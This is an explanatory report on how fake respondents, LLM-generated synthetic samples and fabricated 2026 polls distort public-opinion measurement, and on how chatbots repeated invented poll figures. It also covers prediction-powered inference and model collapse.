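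### Bias that a larger sample does not remove

Suppose a poll of 1,500 people puts one candidate ahead by 51% to 49%, or 765 people to 735. Adding 30 fake answers for the trailing candidate would tie the poll, and they would make up only 2% of all answers.

Pollsters usually deal with a close race by interviewing more people. The margin of error for 1,500 people is about 2.5 points on each candidate's share, and for 15,000 it is 0.8 points. But if 2% of the larger sample is also fake, the larger poll still shows a tie, and shows it with more apparent certainty. The error that fakes add is

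contamination rate × (average fake answer − average genuine answer)

and the number of respondents does not appear in it. Here the leader's share falls by 2% of 51 points, or about one point. A clean poll of 2,400 people is typically off by about that much through chance alone. A poll with this contamination therefore can't be more accurate than a clean poll of 2,400, however many people answer it.

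The damage depends on how the fakes answer. If the 30 fakes had picked a candidate at random, the result would hardly have moved. Random answers distort estimates of rare things more. If 3% of people have a condition and 2% of respondents tick "yes" or "no" at random, the poll's estimate will be 3.9%, nearly a third too high.

Westwood estimates that 10 to 52 fake responses would have changed the leader in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US campaign. Putting the other candidate ahead by more than the margin of error would have taken 55 to 97. These numbers are so low because the race was close. In a poll of 1,599 people, the average size of the seven, ten fakes cancel a lead of 0.6 points and 52 cancel a lead of 3.3 points, but canceling a ten-point lead would take about 160.

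Averaging several polls protects against fake respondents less than we might expect. Westwood simulated ten polls of 1,500 respondents each, with someone planting fewer than 30 fakes in each of five polls. This moves the lead by about two points in those five polls and by one point in the average of all ten, which is enough to make a narrow lead look like a tie. None of the five polls would stand out, because pollsters expect errors of that size.

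These are calculations, and Westwood does not report a real poll that fake responses flipped. Westwood expects surveys open to anyone who clicks on a link to be the most exposed, and surveys that call random phone numbers or recruit by postal address to be safe. During a presidential race, readers may dismiss a strange result because they can compare it with dozens of other polls. Polls on most other subjects are rare, so a bad one may be the only one available.

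### Can a model stand in for respondents?

A *synthetic sample* is a set of survey answers that a model openly generates in place of people. The buyer knows that nobody answered, so this is substitution and not impersonation. It is tempting because real respondents are getting harder to find. Only about 0.5% to 2% of Americans answer a pollster's calls and texts, according to Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*

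A *digital twin* is a simulated respondent that a researcher builds from information about a person, such as age, income and earlier survey answers. The researcher gives this information to a language model and asks it how that person would answer a new question.

Some early results were encouraging. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes two studies, one with twins of more than 1,000 people built from interview transcripts and the other with twins of more than 2,000 people built from their answers to over 500 questions. In the second study, the twins gave the same answer as the real person 72% of the time. That was 88% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers, which implies that people did so about 82% of the time. The twins in the first study reached 85% on the same kind of measure.

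Guessing individuals' answers fairly well doesn't guarantee the right total, though. Suppose twins are wrong about 28% of people on a yes/no question. The total is exactly right if the mistakes in each direction cancel out, but wrong by 28 points if they all run in the same direction.

Verasight, which Morris and colleagues wrote for, sells access to a human panel, so it had a commercial reason to hope that the twins would fail. Its four experiments mostly tested totals. In the first, GPT-4o-mini played 1,500 real respondents, using only their demographic traits and party. It missed Donald Trump's approval rating by about four points, but it misclassified about 20% of the people who disapproved of Trump as supporters, and its errors for Black and Hispanic respondents averaged roughly 15 points. On a question about housing rules, it put the wrong side ahead and almost never answered "don't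 know". Adding voting records, one more known opinion and a stronger model helped on some questions and hurt on others. In a third experiment, on 52 questions ranging from health care to technology, the average error was 14.5 points.

For the fourth experiment, the company tried to build the best system it could. It drew 1,000 people from census records, used statistical models to assign each one a party, past vote and other attitudes, and asked GPT-5.4 how likely that person was to choose each answer to 16 questions. These were the average errors:

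| What the twins estimated | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Voting intention for Congress | 1.8 |
| Trump's approval rating | 2.1 |
| All 16 questions | 6.6 |
| All 16 questions, independents only | 10.4 |
| All 16 questions, Republicans only | 11.7 |
| All 16 questions, Democrats only | 13.8 |
| Awareness of recent events in Venezuela | 12.8 |

The first two errors are close to the sampling error in a real poll of 1,000 people. On both questions, party loyalty nearly determines the answer, and pollsters had already published thousands of results for the model to learn from. The US operation in Venezuela took place after the model's training ended, so its training data did not cover it. The system made Republicans too left-wing and Democrats too right-wing. These errors partly cancelled in the total, so the overall error was smaller than the errors within each party.

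Increasing the synthetic sample from 500 twins to 5,000 lowered the average error only from 6.8 points to 6.7, because a larger sample doesn't remove bias, just as a larger poll doesn't remove the bias from fakes. Morris and colleagues describe synthetic samples as "predictions, not measurements of public opinion".

About 3.6 of the 6.6 points came from the step that assigned each twin a party and other attitudes, before the language model answered anything. Better data on people's politics might therefore improve the results considerably. But the system's political data came from about 15,000 interviews with real people. That many interviews would cost $65,000 to $70,000 on Verasight's panel. A system like this reuses human answers and needs new ones as opinions change.

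The Pew Research Center, a non-profit that does not sell survey panels, reached a similar conclusion on 30 September 2026. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith (2026) reports that twins estimated public opinion poorly and were especially inaccurate for Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, another part of the same report, adds that twins tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and to show some answers as nearly universal. Showing an answer as nearly universal can hide a minority almost completely. If 90% of people hold a view and the twins report 99%, the share who don't hold it appears to be 1% instead of 10%.

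Elections allow a cleaner test because the model can't have seen the result in training. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* describes the company's forecasts for 14 Senate races, which it made with a newer model, GPT-6 Sol, and fixed five weeks before the vote. The forecasts' typical error on the margin between the two parties was 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the day the forecasts were fixed. The forecasts had the right winner in nine of the 14 races, and the polls in ten.

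That is a smaller gap than the report's title suggests. Both methods overestimated the Republicans, by 5.7 and 3.8 points on average, so the 14 races largely repeat one national error and aren't independent tests. A polling average is also harder to match than the single poll a client might otherwise buy, because it combines several polls. Verasight had given the twins an advantage by calibrating them to the 2024 election results and to Pew's figures on party membership, both of which come from real people.

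In the Senate test the twins got the direction of most group differences right but understated their size, whereas Pew's twins exaggerated them. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) helps explain why these results differ. Ratto compared three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada and found that the models shrank group differences on some topics and inflated them on others. The models rarely identified which groups differed most, and they would have been more accurate if they had given everyone the survey's average answer. A researcher therefore can't fix synthetic samples by scaling every difference by the same amount, and would need real answers to know which correction to make.

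Synthetic answers still have uses. A researcher might test a draft questionnaire on a model to find confusing questions before paying people to answer it. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) warns that the risks are particularly serious when researchers use synthetic answers for more than clearly labelled tests like this. The task force would require every survey that uses AI to state how many humans answered, so that nobody could present 5,000 simulated answers as a survey of 5,000 people.

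### How a few real answers can correct a model

Researchers can get more out of a small number of genuine answers by using them to measure a model's mistakes. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues described a general way to do this in *Prediction-powered inference* (*Science*, 2023).

Take a company that has 100,000 customers and wants to know how many would buy a new kettle. A model predicts each customer's answer from past purchases, and 60% of the predictions are "yes". The company then asks 200 customers, chosen at random. The model had predicted that 58% of these 200 would say yes, but only 52% do. The model is therefore about six points too optimistic, and the company lowers its estimate from 60% to 54%. In general, the estimate is

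average prediction for everyone + average of (real answer − prediction) among the people asked

The first part has almost no sampling error because it covers all 100,000 customers. The uncertainty comes from the second part and depends on how much the model's mistakes vary from person to person. If the mistakes vary less than the answers themselves, the company learns more from asking 200 people than it would without the model.

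If the answers have a standard deviation of 1.0 and the model's errors have one of 0.6, the 200 people do the work of

200 × 1.0² / 0.6² ≈ 556

people. At 0.9, they do the work of only 247. At 1.2, they do the work of 139, so the company would do better to ignore this model. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic published a refinement called PPI++ later in 2023, which gives a poor model less weight so that it does little harm.

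This makes each verified answer more valuable. A buyer who would have needed 556 interviews at $4.50 each, or about $2,500, could pay up to $12.50 each for 200 verified interviews without spending more. The higher price could cover a much better identity check or a video call with each person.

It also makes contamination more harmful. Suppose 30% of the 200 customers paste the question into the same model and submit its answer. Their answers always match the predictions, so the company calculates that the model is 4.2 points too optimistic instead of six, and estimates 55.8% instead of 54%. The errors also appear to vary less, with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the 200 answers seem to give as much precision as nearly 800. The company ends up more confident in a worse estimate. If all 200 had used the model, the company would find no errors.

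The same number of planted answers also has more effect in a small sample. Ten planted answers are 5% of 200 but less than 2% of 556. A buyer who cuts the number of interviews should therefore spend at least some of the savings on checking who the remaining respondents are.

The people surveyed also have to be representative of the company's customers. If the 200 are the ones who enjoy surveys, the company corrects the model to fit their tastes rather than those of its customers in general.

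### Training models on their own output

Developers also use human writing and judgments to build AI models. The best-known warning about running short of this data is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, which Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

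When models train on earlier models' answers, rare views disappear first, because each model learns from only a sample of what the previous one could have produced. If one answer in 100 expresses an unusual view and the next model trains on 100 generated answers, the chance that none of them contains the view is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. Once the view has dropped out, later models trained only on generated answers cannot recover it.

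In those experiments each generation's output replaced the data before it, which is not how developers usually work. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues studied what happens when developers keep the original human data and add the generated data to it. They proved for a simple statistical model that when new data replaces old, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations, so it is ten times as large after ten. When the data accumulates, the error is at most 1.55 times as large after ten generations and never exceeds about 1.64 times. Their experiments with models that generate text, images and molecules showed a similar pattern.

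*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports a less reassuring result. In another simplified setting, it shows that if as little as one training example in 1,000 is synthetic, adding more data can eventually stop improving the model. As in polling, a fixed share of biased data leaves an error that a larger sample doesn't remove. The two findings are compatible because an error can stay within limits without shrinking as data is added.

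The prediction of model collapse has not held up well. Developers now train on large amounts of model-written text, usually after filtering or checking it, and models have kept improving. Developers also still have the human writing they collected before chatbots, but it can't contain people's reactions to anything that has happened since. The 12.8-point error on Venezuela is a small example of how a model can go wrong about an event when nobody has yet asked people about it.

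Prediction markets and forecasting sites face a related loss, because a crowd of people who consult the same chatbot supplies fewer independent forecasts.

### Polls that asked nobody

Two cases from the 2026 US midterm campaign show how widely invented answers can spread. The people who published the polls made up the data, so neither case is evidence about AI agents on survey panels.

In August an unknown firm called Median Strategies published fake polls of the Democratic primary for governor in Wisconsin, the governor's race in Nevada and the mayoral race in Los Angeles. The Los Angeles poll had Mayor Karen Bass about 12 points ahead of Nithya Raman, and the Bass campaign shared it as evidence of momentum. The Wisconsin poll had Francesca Hong 23 points ahead of David Crowley (Washington Examiner, *Fake polling firm says it published misleading report showing large lead*, 2026). Median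 admitted the fabrication on 17 August, after the Los Angeles Times asked questions, and called the project a "short-term social experiment". "No individuals responded to survey questions," AAPOR (2026) said two days later. In *Reading the 2026 Polls*, Traugott blames a weakness in campaign coverage and the outsized role polls play in it.

Accounts that collect polls on social media spread Median's numbers, but The New York Times, Real Clear Politics and the polling site FiftyPlusOne kept them out of their databases, as ABC News' *Fake polling from mysterious company highlights danger of unvetted election surveys* (2026) reports. The polls lacked basic information, such as who ran the firm, and Median didn't answer questions from the Times or FiftyPlusOne. Mary Radcliffe, FiftyPlusOne's head of research, conceded that a faker could have given plausible answers.

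A firm called Wedgewood Polls got much further. It released a poll of Louisiana's Senate primary in June and a run of general-election polls through the autumn, and the Times, FiftyPlusOne, VoteHub and Decision Desk HQ all included them. On 15 October Wedgewood gave FiftyPlusOne its raw data. FiftyPlusOne investigated the data and asked for comment, and on 20 October Wedgewood admitted that it had been inventing results and that there was no "real data behind the vast majority of our releases". Decision Desk HQ removed 17 of its polls.

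By then the figures had also reached chatbots. *Fake Polls, Misleading AI Answers* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) describes a project that had been putting common voter questions about 63 races to seven AI and search services since 24 July. The project found 869 answers across 15 races that quoted a Wedgewood poll. These were only 0.6% of the roughly 152,000 answers collected, but the share was presumably much higher in the races Wedgewood had covered. Of 122 answers about the Georgia races, 34 described Wedgewood's poll as the most recent one, and none that the group reviewed cast doubt on the firm. Copilot repeated the figures most often, in 298 answers, and Gemini least often, in 13.

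The chatbots found Wedgewood's numbers in the tables of sites that collect polls, such as 270toWin, which 481 of the answers cited. None of the answers cited Wedgewood's own website. Each site that listed the firm made it look more established. The data stop on the day of the confession, so they can't show how quickly the fakes disappeared from later answers.

Fake polls could contaminate synthetic samples too. In one version of Verasight's twin system, a language model researched each question, estimated the national result and moved the twins' answers partway towards it. If the model relied on a site that listed Wedgewood's polls, the invented numbers would influence the twins' answers.

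Someone who wants to mislead the public can invent a whole poll more cheaply than they can buy panel accounts to plant fake respondents in a real one. Planted respondents are harder to spot, though, because the result carries a respected pollster's name and the pollster can honestly answer every question about its methods. FiftyPlusOne was able to catch Wedgewood through its raw data, though no client had caught Op4G that way in ten years. A poll shifted by a few planted respondents would be harder to catch from its raw data because almost all of that data would be real.

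### Who pays for the loss?

Survey panelists lose income when buyers need fewer of them. In the prediction-powered example, the buyer pays 200 people instead of 556, so pay per answer would have to rise to 2.8 times its current level to keep panelists' total income the same. Specialists may get a rise like that, but people whose answers a model predicts well have little bargaining power. Pay for general data labelling has already fallen on some projects, while experts' rates have held up better. Cheaper research might lead buyers to run more surveys, which would restore some of the work, but none of the evidence so far measures that effect.

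Researchers with small budgets lose the cheap opt-in sample, which let a student survey 1,000 people for $1,500 plus fees. The safest replacement is a probability-based panel, whose members can't open extra accounts or take surveys all day. The Pew Research Center says fraud makes little sense on its own panel because members answer fewer than two surveys a month for an average of $11 each, so someone who had an AI system answer would make about $22 a month. Pew compares this with a hypothetical $30,000 a month from five AI accounts on opt-in panels, a figure that leaves out bans and daily limits.

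At Pew's rate, paying 1,000 people costs $11,000, not counting the cost of finding them. One provider charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of that size, according to AM 920 The Answer's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*. Large companies and well-funded institutes can afford this, but students and local charities probably can't, and may turn to synthetic samples instead. These samples are most accurate on questions that bigger organisations have already paid to ask. The twins do badly on the kind of question a charity might ask, such as what local tenants think of a new housing rule.

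Groups that pollsters already struggle to reach stand to lose the most. In a sample of 1,000, a group that makes up 5% of the population contributes about 50 people, which gives a margin of error of 14 points. To correct a model's predictions for that group with 200 genuine answers, a researcher would have to screen about 4,000 people, some of whom would falsely claim to belong to it. Identity checks can also shut out members who have no documents or who distrust whoever is asking.

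Models are also least accurate for many of the same people. Ratto found larger errors for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. The models erased some differences between groups in what people reported about their lives, including their access to services. A health department that used such a model to find out who struggles to see a doctor could wrongly conclude that all groups have about the same trouble.
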